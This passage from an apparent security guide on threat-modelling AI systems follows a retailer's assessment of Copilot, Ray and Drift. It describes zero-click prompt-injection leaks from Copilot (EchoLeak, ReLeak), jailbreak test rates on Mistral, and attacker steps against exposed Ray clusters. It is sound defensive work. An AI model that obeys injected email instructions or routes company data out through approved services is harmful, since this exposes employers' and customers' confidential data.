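According to Ravia of Aim, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation". Aim had a commercial reason to say this because it sells protection against such attacks, but the claim seems correct for early 2025. The settings available then could limit what an attacker stole but not prevent the theft.

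The most useful of those measures is to limit what Copilot may read. The retailer can remove the careless permission on the payroll folder, which would also stop curious employees from reading it. It can also attach a sensitivity label to its most confidential documents and configure Copilot not to process anything with that label. This works only for correctly labelled documents. Microsoft also warned that the preview of the feature covered only emails sent since the start of 2025, that Copilot could still process a labelled attachment to an unlabelled email, and that a change could take four hours to apply.

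The retailer can now also stop Copilot from quoting, summarising or relying on emails from other organisations, using a setting announced in Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). A preview came out in June 2026, a year after Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak. In November, Microsoft postponed the general release from early 2027 to June 2027. The setting is off by default, so it protects only customers who turn it on.

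Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the preview. Blocked emails stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find them. The block also applied to old emails, so employees could suddenly get different answers to the same question. Emails from a sister company with a separate Microsoft account counted as external, even when the two companies had formally linked their accounts.

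The main drawback for the retailer is that the finance director could no longer ask Copilot about the supplier's price list. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the block only to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives. That seems a sensible compromise, though the buyers who deal with suppliers all day would still be at risk because they could keep using Copilot in this way.

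Blocking outside email would have stopped EchoLeak at its first stage. It doesn't stop instructions that arrive in a shared document or on a web page. The block checks the sender's domain, so if a colleague forwards a malicious email, Copilot will probably treat it as internal.

### What only the supplier can fix

Only Microsoft can change how Copilot builds a prompt, filters incoming text or handles links in an answer. Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into two types. A probabilistic defence, such as a filter trained to recognise prompt injection, makes an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic defence, such as a rule that a program never loads images from outside, is meant to guarantee that one particular attack fails. Microsoft says it can't block every injection, so it tries to design its products to prevent a successful one from doing harm. In separate guidance, it advises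 other organisations to assume that such attacks are inevitable.

EchoLeak showed that a deterministic defence can fail if its designers don't know every route it has to cover. The program's list of approved addresses was strictly enforced, but it failed because one of the approved services would contact any address on request.

Reddy and Gujral propose stricter separation inside the prompt, by marking outside text and making access to private files depend on where an instruction came from. Microsoft's researchers are working on a related approach, FIDES, which tracks the source of each piece of information and restricts what an agent can do with it. These ideas address the second and third stages in the table, where Copilot had no safeguard. Marking the text is a weaker measure than restricting access, because the model could still follow instructions in marked text. Both measures would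 make Copilot less useful, since much of its value comes from combining outside emails with internal files.

The retailer can't build any of this, but its threat model shouldn't leave the space blank or fill it with "Microsoft handles this". Following the advice of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues on parts that a firm can't inspect, the retailer could record its assumption like this:

| Field | Entry |
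|---|---|
| Assumption | Copilot's answers can't send company data to outsiders |
| Responsible | Microsoft |
| Basis | Microsoft's published description; the retailer has run no test |
| Known failures | EchoLeak, SearchLeak and three ReLeak attacks |
| Loss if it fails again | Anything the affected employee can open |
| Limits on the loss | Labels on payroll and contract files; outside email blocked for directors |
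| Who acts | The head of IT, who can switch Copilot off |
| Next review | When Microsoft adds a feature or researchers report a flaw, and within six months at the latest |

The line on known failures includes SearchLeak, which The Next Web reported in June 2026. It could expose emails, calendar entries and files after an employee clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft website. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published in December by the former Aim team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, describes three more zero-click attacks. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

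Researchers have broken the assumption at least five times in two years. Microsoft's quick fixes are some comfort, but the retailer should plan for another failure and word its compliance claims accordingly. It can truthfully tell a customer that it reviews its supplier's security record and restricts what Copilot reads, but not that Copilot won't leak the customer's contract.

### How good threat models are

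A completed table can look thorough and still omit threats. In *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, Karagjaur (2025) tried to measure the quality of a threat model. Karagjaur drew on 45 publications to build a general threat model with 13 classes of attack in 24 variants, then compared it with a real language model, Mistral Small 3.1. The threat model received a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1.

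The score measures how many of the threat model's seven system assets had a counterpart in the real system. Six did fully, and if the seventh counted as half, the result is 6.5 ÷ 7 = 0.93. This matters because a threat model of the wrong system is worthless, but the score doesn't measure how many real threats the model would have found. The retailer's six-step description of Copilot could match every component without helping anyone find the fifth stage of EchoLeak.

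The thesis also tested one threat by sending Mistral's model 100 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks. Of the prompts that applied, 78% produced harmful output. With Mistral's official safety measure switched on, 70% still did, so the measure prevented only about one in ten of the harmful outputs. These percentages are weak evidence about Copilot, because the sample is small and covers a single model from 2025, and because a user's jailbreak isn't the same as an outsider's injection. Still, a team that wrote "safety measure enabled" beside this threat would have been correct but almost as exposed as before. The retailer should record how often a mitigation worked in a test, or state that nobody has tested it.

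Flaws that researchers find later are a harder test of a threat model. The retailer's table does moderately well on the three ReLeak attacks. All of them begin with an email that Copilot retrieves, which the email column covers. Data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. The information disclosure row covers the first two routes, at least in general terms. It would probably have missed the third, because the six steps describe an assistant that only writes answers, not one that runs code. SearchLeak began with a link, so the email column doesn't cover it, and blocking outside email wouldn't have helped.

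Both misses come from the description of the data flows, which left out a step for running code and another for links that open Copilot's search. With those steps included, the six STRIDE questions would have worked well enough. Suppliers add such features without asking their customers, so a description that was accurate last year may already be wrong. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that a threat model built around assets lasts longer than one built around known attacks, because a team can check each new attack against the same analysis. That seems right for the list of what Copilot can read, which has changed little, but the routes in and out need regular checking.

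The retailer can also test how much its threat model depends on who wrote it by having two people fill in the 18 cells separately and then compare their lists. If one lists 12 threats and the other 10, with six in common, each has missed at least four that the other found. The method for estimating undiscovered AI tools suggests a total of 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 threats, of which the pair have found 16. This estimate will be too low if the two share blind spots, as colleagues tend to. Two finance staff might both think of false invoices but overlook image addresses, so at least one of the pair should come from outside the team that uses Copilot.

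## Matching systems to known vulnerabilities: the disputed flaw in Ray

Microsoft could repair EchoLeak for its customers, but an organisation that runs software itself has to find out about published flaws and deal with them. It usually starts by looking up the name and version of each component in a public database. This works for many flaws, but it can fail badly when people disagree about whether something is a flaw, as happened with Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers.

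### From a component to a recorded result

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, from a project still at an early stage, describes each test by its objective, method, expected result and remedy. The same form suits a check for known vulnerabilities. The objective is to find every published flaw that an attacker could use against a system, and the expected result is a written answer for each one. The method has five steps:

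| Step | What the team does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Takes each package's exact name and version from the bill of materials | The program contains copied code that the list omits |
| Look up | Searches the CVE list and other databases | A database lacks the flaw or uses another name for the package |
| Match | Compares the installed version with the affected versions | The published range is wrong, or a supplier repaired an old version without renumbering it |
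| Check reach | Finds out whether an attacker can get to the flawed code | The team reads the program's code but not its network settings |
| Record | Writes down the result, the reason and the date | Nobody looks again after a change |

Teams search several databases because each adds something different. NIST's database, NVD, adds severity scores and product names to CVE entries. Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) lists packages under the names that programmers use to install them. GitHub, where many programmers store code, has its own database, which supplies alerts through a service called Dependabot.

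Checking whether an attacker can reach the flawed code removes many false alarms. If a package has a flaw in the part that opens images, and the system never opens an image, an attacker probably can't use it. The team can then publish a statement in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which allows four answers: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. "Not affected" needs a reason, for example that the flawed code never runs or that another protection blocks the attack. This is more useful than leaving the match out of a report without explanation, because a customer can question the reason.

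### Why Ray's makers disputed the flaw

Suppose the retailer trains its own model to forecast demand and uses Ray to divide the work among eight rented computers. Ray manages them as one group, called a cluster. A programmer sends a job, which can be any set of commands, to a control page called the dashboard, and Ray runs it.

In August 2023 the security company Bishop Fox told Anyscale, which maintains Ray, that the dashboard accepted jobs without a login. Bishop Fox (2023) showed that one web request could make Ray run a command that reads the computer's list of user accounts, and a second could fetch the list. The flaw became CVE-2023-48022 that November, with a CVSS score of 9.8.

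Anyscale fixed four other reported flaws but disputed this one. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray is meant to run whatever code people send it. On this view, anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the security boundary, so the missing login gives them no power beyond what they were meant to have. The cluster's owner has to keep outsiders away from it. Anyscale had also held back from adding a login because users might rely on it and fail to secure their networks. But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add one as an extra layer of protection.

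This position is reasonable, since a command line also runs whatever its user types and that isn't considered a vulnerability. Ray's documentation told users to isolate the cluster, and Google Cloud has published advice on how to do so. A company that follows this advice can run Ray without letting strangers send it commands.

The weaker part of Anyscale's case is its assumption that users would follow the warning, because the project's own examples contradicted it. Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, found that Ray's deployment guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on every network connection. This could open the dashboard to the internet, depending on the firewall. Industry experts whom Oligo consulted hadn't heard of the job interface.

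### What the attackers did

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months. The earliest sign of the attacks dated from 5 September 2023, before the CVE entry existed. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole password data. Oligo also found that the compromised machines held working credentials for databases, OpenAI accounts, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack. An intruder with a Stripe credential could take money from a company even if its AI model had nothing to do with payments.

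Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign, by a different group. Their account for Oligo shows how little the attackers had to break:

1. They sent a small test job to addresses across the internet. Any Ray server that ran it contacted them and so revealed that it was open.
2. They sent a second job that counted the cluster's processors and claimed about 60% of them, probably to avoid notice.
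3. They used Ray's own scheduling feature to start their program on every machine in the cluster.
4. They made each machine fetch new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab.
5. They mined cryptocurrency, attacked other servers and searched for more open clusters.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025. The attackers moved to GitHub within days, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the attack code, because it contained needless explanatory comments. One compromised server gave access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets.

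### How many servers were exposed

Published counts of exposed Ray systems differ widely. In March 2024, Oligo reported thousands of exposed and compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. In the same week, Censys, which scans the internet, counted 315 exposed dashboards worldwide in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). It also reported that 77% of them had a login page, so some owners may have put a password in front of Ray. The two companies may have counted different things, since a cluster with one dashboard can contain hundreds of machines.

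Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in November 2025, using data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They note that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A caption in their article describes a tenfold increase, but the text compares the new figure with "the few thousand" seen earlier, which would be a much larger rise. Exposure probably did grow, because more companies were using Ray, but 230,000 is a count of visible addresses, and nobody has published a reliable number of victims.

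The retailer doesn't need the exact figure. The attackers searched automatically, with almost no effort per address, so even a small firm with one open dashboard should expect them to find it.

### What the scanners reported

The label "disputed" on a CVE entry means that someone questions the entry, and the CVE programme doesn't decide who is right. Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed entries, and that OSV didn't contain the Ray flaw in March 2024. A security team could therefore scan a server that attackers were already using and get a clean report.

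The entry was also hard for software to read. In MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the main fields for vendor, product and version all contain "n/a". CISA added a supplement that names Ray but lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two that Bishop Fox had examined. A scanner that compares exact version numbers would miss 2.7.0, which also had no login.

GitHub's entry, which OSV republishes as *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), covers every version up to 2.49.2. GitHub says it reviewed the entry on 30 September 2025, and it sends Dependabot alerts only for entries it has reviewed. Programmers who relied on those alerts probably heard nothing about the flaw for almost two years.

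These are the results that a scanner would get from the two lists of versions:

| Ray version | CISA's list | GitHub's list | Login built into Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7.0 | No match | Match | None |
| 2.8.0 | Match | Match | None |
| 2.50.0 | No match | No match | None |
| 2.52.0 | No match | No match | Available, but off by default |
| 2.60.1 | No match | No match | On by default for some clusters |

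If the retailer upgraded from 2.49.2 to 2.50.0, its version would no longer match GitHub's list, but a stranger who could reach the dashboard could still send it commands. No release had fixed the flaw, so the upper limit of the range probably reflects the newest version at the time of the review.

Scanners could produce false alarms too. In early 2025 the same behaviour received a second CVE number, which GitLab's *CVE-2024-57000* (2025) marks as withdrawn because it duplicates the first. A scanner with outdated data would count one problem twice. A cluster running version 2.40.0 on a properly isolated network would also match GitHub's list, even though no outsider could attack it.

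Some databases even list the wrong type of flaw. Bishop Fox originally swapped the CVE numbers of this flaw and another, which lets an attacker make Ray fetch web addresses on the attacker's behalf. It corrected the mistake on 4 December 2023, but NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still classifies the missing login as the other type. A team that relied on this label could block web requests but leave the dashboard open.

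### Checking the deployment as well as the version

For a different flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, a version check is enough. A malicious web page could use the flaw to send commands to a copy of Ray on a programmer's own computer. Ray 2.52.0 fixed it, and Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, says that "upgrading is the entire remediation". The retailer can resolve this flaw by checking its version and upgrading if necessary.

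To assess the disputed flaw, the retailer has to find out who can reach the dashboard and whether it requires a login. Neither fact appears in a bill of materials. Two companies can run identical copies of Ray and face very different risks if one keeps the dashboard on a private network and the other has opened it to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz likewise advise companies to know how their components are configured and exposed, as well as which ones they have.

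Anyscale released a tool for part of this check in March 2024. A script on the cluster has an outside server try to connect to the ports that Ray uses (a port is a numbered connection point on a computer). According to Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), the tool can miss an opening if the firewall sends traffic to Ray from a different outside port, and it can give a warning about a port that belongs to another program or already requires a login. The retailer should therefore also read its firewall rules and try sending a harmless job to its own cluster from an outside connection.

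The retailer's record might read: "Ray 2.50.0 has no login. The firewall admits only two named office computers. A test job sent from outside failed on 1 December. Repeat the test after any change to the network." In VEX terms, the retailer could call the system "not affected" because an existing protection blocks the attack. That answer would become false if somebody opened the firewall to let a contractor work from home.

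### What Ray has changed since

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added token authentication, but users had to turn it on. When it is on, every user and machine must present a shared secret. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, says the feature makes security by default "the new norm". Ray's *Token Authentication* still gave the default as "disabled" in May 2026, and Saglam confirmed in August that it hadn't changed.

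The default began to change with version 2.59.0, released on 2 October 2026. Ray now creates a token automatically when a program starts a new cluster on its own machine. If somebody starts the main computer of a larger cluster by hand and no token exists, Ray 2.59 displays a warning but runs without a login. Version 2.61 will require a token for every cluster unless the owner turns the requirement off. As of 29 November, the newest release on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, was 2.60.1, so the retailer's eight rented computers could run a fully updated Ray with no login.

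Many companies will also stay on older versions for some time. In pepy.tech's October figures for *ray*, versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up more than half of the previous quarter's downloads. Some of those downloads came from automated systems, so the figures don't show how many clusters run each version, but they suggest that old defaults will persist.

The new login only partly supports the critics' case. Tokens don't expire, and an eavesdropper can read one if the connection isn't encrypted. Ray's *Security* still tells users to put the cluster on a controlled network and treats the token as an additional measure. Anyscale was right that a login can't replace isolation, but a login would have stopped attackers who simply sent jobs to open dashboards, even where users had never read the documentation.

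### How the CVE programme and NVD treat AI flaws in 2026

The CVE programme numbers flaws in AI products, such as Ray and Copilot, under its general rules, not a separate system for AI. Those rules give weight to what a product's maker intended. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck issued a new CVE number for Ray 2.52.0 because the software's login was off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the programme rejected the number because the behaviour wasn't a vulnerability under the vendor's security model and the number conflicted with the older, disputed entry.

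That decision is consistent with Anyscale's argument, but it is little help to a company whose dashboard is open. Not every database followed it. OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) still listed the rejected flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3, after an update in February 2026. The retailer could get a critical warning or none, depending on which database its scanner used.

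Flaws in AI products wait in the same NVD queue as any others. A backlog built up after NIST slowed its analysis in early 2024. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every new entry and gave priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and to flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government considers critical. A flaw in a little-known AI package may meet none of these conditions. Its entry will still appear in NVD, but it may lack the product names and versions that a scanner needs to find a match.

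GitHub also reviews only some entries. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* reports on a study of 288,604 entries from 2019 to 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed about 8%. GitHub imports entries automatically from NVD, and many of the unreviewed ones probably concern software outside the package systems it covers, so not all of them are waiting for review. Still, the retailer should search at least two databases and include disputed entries in its results.

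### Recording AI weaknesses that have no CVE

Even a complete search would miss some of the most important weaknesses in an AI system. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that malicious prompts and poisoned training data don't fit the CVE definition, which concerns weaknesses in products. CVE entries for them would also have little practical use, because an entry helps when many people run the same product and can check whether their version is affected. Every language model is open to prompt injection to some degree, so there is no unaffected version to switch to. If an attacker poisoned the retailer's own sales data, a public entry would help nobody, because no other company has that dataset.

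EchoLeak received a CVE number because it concerned one route for data to leave Microsoft's product, and Microsoft could close that route. The model's general tendency to follow injected instructions remained, and it has no CVE number.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities, since the existing lists were developed for traditional software. Such a database would help with flaws in a public dataset or a freely available model that thousands of firms build on. It couldn't cover weaknesses that depend on one firm's data, permissions and connections.

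Firms can put those in a risk register, an internal list of risks with a person responsible for each. Guidance on AI incidents from OWASP (2025) recommends adding generative AI risks to the register that a company already uses for its other risks. Snyk's *OWASP AI Exchange*, a security company's summary of another OWASP guide, adds that the firm should decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. The retailer might record two weaknesses in its refund chatbot like this:

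| Field | Prompt injection | Poisoned customer review |
|---|---|---|
| Internal number | AI-001 | AI-002 |
| Weakness | The model may follow instructions in a customer's message | The chatbot may repeat a false refund policy from a review |
| ATLAS entry | LLM Prompt Injection | RAG Poisoning |
| Version tested | Model name, supplier and test date | Date of the search index |
| Evidence | It approved 3 of 50 false refunds | It repeated a planted policy in 4 of 20 conversations |
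| Decision | Reduce: check every refund against an order | Avoid: remove reviews from the index |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |
| Test again | When the supplier changes the model | When anyone adds a new source to the index |

These numbers are invented, but a real register needs figures like them so that the next reader can tell whether the chatbot has improved.

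The retailer can copy the internal numbers into its test reports and contracts, so that a weakness without a CVE is as easy to track as one with a CVE. Its compliance claims should also match its register. After a clean scan, it can say that it found no unresolved entries for its listed packages in two named databases on a given date. Saying that the chatbot has no known vulnerabilities would be false, because the register lists at least one.

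## Mapping what an outside AI service can reach: the Salesloft Drift breach

A company that buys an AI service over the internet can't check the supplier's firewall the way a company running Ray can check its own, and it often has no version number to look up. But it can find out what it has allowed the service to read. In August 2025, attackers stole the permissions that customers had granted to a chat agent called Drift and used them to copy records from many of those customers.

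### How an access token works

Suppose the retailer buys a chat assistant for its business customers' web page and wants it to save each enquiry in Salesforce, the online service where the retailer keeps customer records. The assistant needs access to Salesforce even at night, when no employee is there to log in. Most services now provide this kind of access through OAuth, a standard way to let one program into another without sharing a password.

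To grant this access, a Drift customer opens the settings, clicks "Connect Account", logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection, according to the instructions in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Salesforce then issues tokens (long strings of characters), which the supplier stores. The program sends an access token whenever it requests data. When that token expires, the program uses a refresh token to get a new one.

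A scope is the kind of access that a token allows. According to Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values*, `api` lets a program use the organisation's data through Salesforce's programming interfaces, including the one for bulk exports. The scope `full` covers everything the logged-in user can reach, and `refresh_token` lets the program keep working while the user is offline. None of these scopes limits access to particular records. If an administrator connects the chat assistant through an account that can read every customer's file, a token with the `api` scope can probably read them all, even though the assistant only needs to add enquiries.

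By default, Salesforce has kept refresh tokens valid until a user or administrator revokes them. Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends limiting refresh tokens to 90 days and access tokens to 15 minutes, and its *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* describes an option that cancels a refresh token after 30 days without use. The 15-minute limit does little to stop a thief who also has the refresh token.

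A thief needs no password because the usual kind of token, which Jones and Hardt (2012) call a bearer token in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, works for whoever holds it. Two-step login doesn't stop the thief either, because the customer already completed the login when granting access, and the token is proof of that.

### How the attackers used Drift's tokens

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, and Drift is its chat agent for company websites. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate the breach. Mandiant found that between March and June 2025 the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's systems on the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens.

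The public accounts don't explain how the attacker got into GitHub. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security company SpecterOps, suggests that the code stored there contained keys to AWS. It labels parts of its reconstruction as speculation, but the suggestion about the keys is plausible because Clari/Salesloft lists replacing "secrets found in code" among the repairs.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence team, describes the next stage. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The researchers think these credentials were the main target. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from a related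 product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Cloudflare, which provides security and other network services for websites, published an hour-by-hour account of how an attacker stole data from its Salesforce records (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker first logged in on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days they counted Cloudflare's customer accounts, studied how its support team handled cases and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from other logs.

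Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The login company Okta was among the 700 targets, but the attacker failed to get into its records, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. CyberScoop counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly disclosed some involvement.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, three days after the theft from Cloudflare. Cloudflare didn't hear about the problem until 23 August. Salesloft had said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Google also revoked the Drift Email tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which work much like tokens, had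 to cancel those keys themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

### Tracing what one token can reach

A customer could have worked out beforehand what it stood to lose. To do this, it follows each token from the service that holds it to the data it opens, then looks in that data for secrets that open something else. This is one such row, turned on its side and filled in from Cloudflare's report:

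| Item | Cloudflare's case | Where a customer can look in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Drift, which let website visitors contact the company | The AI inventory |
| Token | The credential that connected Drift to Salesforce | Salesforce's list of connected apps |
| Scope | Not published, but enough to list all types of record and run a bulk export | The connected app's settings |
| Data reachable | At least the text of support cases and customers' contact details | The permissions of the account behind the token |
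| Secrets in that data | 104 Cloudflare API tokens, and possibly customers' other passwords and keys | A search of the records |
| Further systems | Customers' Cloudflare accounts, and anything the other secrets open | The owner of each secret |

The row should list everything the token can reach, which may be more than an attacker takes. Cloudflare says the attacker obtained only support case data. But its timeline includes a query for the names and email addresses of up to 20 users, so the token could probably reach other records.

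The secrets are the easiest item to miss. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some had done so anyway. After the breach, Cloudflare's staff wrote tools to search the stolen text for strings that looked like the company's own tokens, a search they could have run on the support cases beforehand. They found 104 tokens, replaced them all, and saw no sign of misuse.

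Each secret then needs its own row. Suppose a courier once emailed the retailer a password for the courier's delivery system, and an employee saved the email in Salesforce. The retailer's chat assistant can now indirectly open that system, which might hold thousands of home addresses. The retailer keeps adding rows until it reaches data that contains no secrets. SpecterOps, which sells software for tracing such routes, contrasts this with a plain list of permissions, where "the chat assistant can read support cases" looks harmless.

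The map should have a row for every token, because one service may hold several. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but the attacker might have had access to one employee's mailbox through Drift Email. A customer that had listed only the Salesforce connection could have believed Salesloft's early statement and left the mailbox exposed until Google's warning.

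A customer's map would have shown how much depended on Salesloft's security. ETSI's provision on permissions requires this kind of assessment. The map would not have revealed the intruder in Salesloft's GitHub account.

### What customers could change

The security companies Okta and Zscaler both used Drift, but only Zscaler lost data. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from approved internet addresses, and the attacker connected from other addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the most important control that prevented a breach. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but had left its token active, intending to retire it by the end of August. *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* (Curry, 2025) reports that the attacker obtained customers' contact details, licensing information and text from some of Zscaler's support cases.

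A map would have given Zscaler a reason to revoke the token in July, because the row would have shown an unused service beside data that customers expected Zscaler to protect. To use Okta's measure, the retailer would need a list of addresses from each supplier. Drift had published one, but David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that setting up such limits can take days or weeks of testing.

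Okta sells login security, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but its own logs support the claim. The measure has a limit, because the attacker had already entered Drift's systems on AWS and might have been able to send requests from an approved address. Bradbury thought a single script had attacked all the customers at once and noted that the attackers weren't persistent, so a more patient attacker might have got through.

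Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also recommends tying each token cryptographically to the program that received it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. The retailer can use this only if the supplier and Salesforce both support it.

Cloudflare chose to replace the secrets for its connected services every week. That limits how long a stolen token works, but the attacker copied the support cases less than five days after first logging in. An intruder who was still inside the supplier's systems could also steal the replacement. It would also help the retailer to delete old passwords from its records, because that limits the harm even when a stolen token works.

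### Why an ordinary supplier breach belongs in an AI inventory

The tokens gave the attacker direct access to the data the chatbot was connected to, so the attacker did not need to fool the chatbot. None of the published accounts describes an attack on Drift's model. Curry calls the breach a supply chain incident, and Zscaler responded by reviewing its suppliers.

Later breaches support that description. In October 2025 attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships, and Okta says the same controls protected it again. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports a similar theft through a market intelligence service in June 2026. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes all three campaigns to one criminal group. If the method works just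 as well on software that isn't a chatbot, a security manager could reasonably list Drift as a supplier and leave it off the AI inventory.

The manager would be right about the cause, but the entry still belongs in the AI inventory. The connections that failed are part of the AI system, and the retailer needs the same facts about its own chat assistant to assess prompt injection. The retailer can keep one record for both purposes and link it to the supplier list.

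The supplier list can also miss AI tools, because such lists usually start from contracts and an employee can connect a tool to company data without one.

### The employee who clicked "Allow All"

This happened at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee signed up for its AI Office Suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The suite's agents could create presentations and documents and act in a user's other applications. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, so a list of Vercel's suppliers might well have omitted the tool.

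An intruder entered Context.ai's systems in March 2026 and probably stole some users' tokens. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then reached internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, where programmers often store passwords and keys. The customers had not marked these variables as "sensitive", an option that stops anyone from reading them back. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials and closed the incident on 16 October.

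Arcade, which sells security for AI agents, argues that the cause was a familiar one, a supplier storing long-lived tokens with broad permissions. That seems right, and it makes the sign-in records more important. A search of Vercel's records could have found the tool and its "Allow All" permission before the attacker used them. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. The retailer can require an administrator to approve these requests, which would also alert whoever keeps the inventory to new AI tools.

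### What certificates could have told Drift's customers

Companies with security certificates were almost certainly among the victims. More than 20 of the nearly 40 companies in CyberScoop's count were security vendors, which commonly hold certificates because their customers ask for them. But Cloudflare and Zscaler don't discuss certificates in their incident reports, and nobody has published a comparison of certified and uncertified Drift customers. Security vendors may make up a large share of the count only because they are more willing than other firms to disclose a breach.

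Curry told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and "probably hundreds, if not thousands" of others. Clari/Salesloft now advertises yearly outside audits and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, but it doesn't say whether the 2025 audits covered how Drift stored its tokens. Zscaler could not have learned from the questionnaire what its own token opened, because that depended on Zscaler's permissions and on what its staff had written in support cases. The questionnaires may still have led customers to reject worse suppliers, and this evidence doesn't prove that Salesloft answered them untruthfully.

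A customer's own security certificate couldn't have kept its token safe, because Salesloft held the tokens for every customer. Settings at the customer's end, such as Okta's limits on IP addresses, determined whether a stolen token worked. An auditor who samples a firm's connections may never check the one for its chatbot. A buyer worried about a particular AI service should therefore ask the firm for that service's row in the mapping and the date someone last checked it.

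## Ranking the mitigations: a worked example with four systems

An organisation that has listed its AI systems, modelled the threats to them and looked up their known flaws usually finds more problems than it has the resources to fix. Public scores can help it rank published software flaws. For weaknesses that have no public entry, it has to estimate for itself how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

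### What the public measures tell a team

A flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications by joining blocks on a screen, can illustrate all four common measures. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, affects versions before 1.3.0 and lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in.

This flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the severity score. Version 3.1 gives that score to any flaw that is easy to exploit over a network, requires no account and no action by a victim, and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, if the harm stays within the flawed component. The disputed flaw in Ray also scores 9.8. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) found 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 among about 38,000 from 2025, so a team that can fix only 500 of them needs another way to choose.

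The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It comes from FIRST, an association of incident response teams that also maintains CVSS. A machine learning model recalculates the scores daily from facts such as the vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and published attack code. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that EPSS doesn't account for a firm's own protections or the damage an attack would do.

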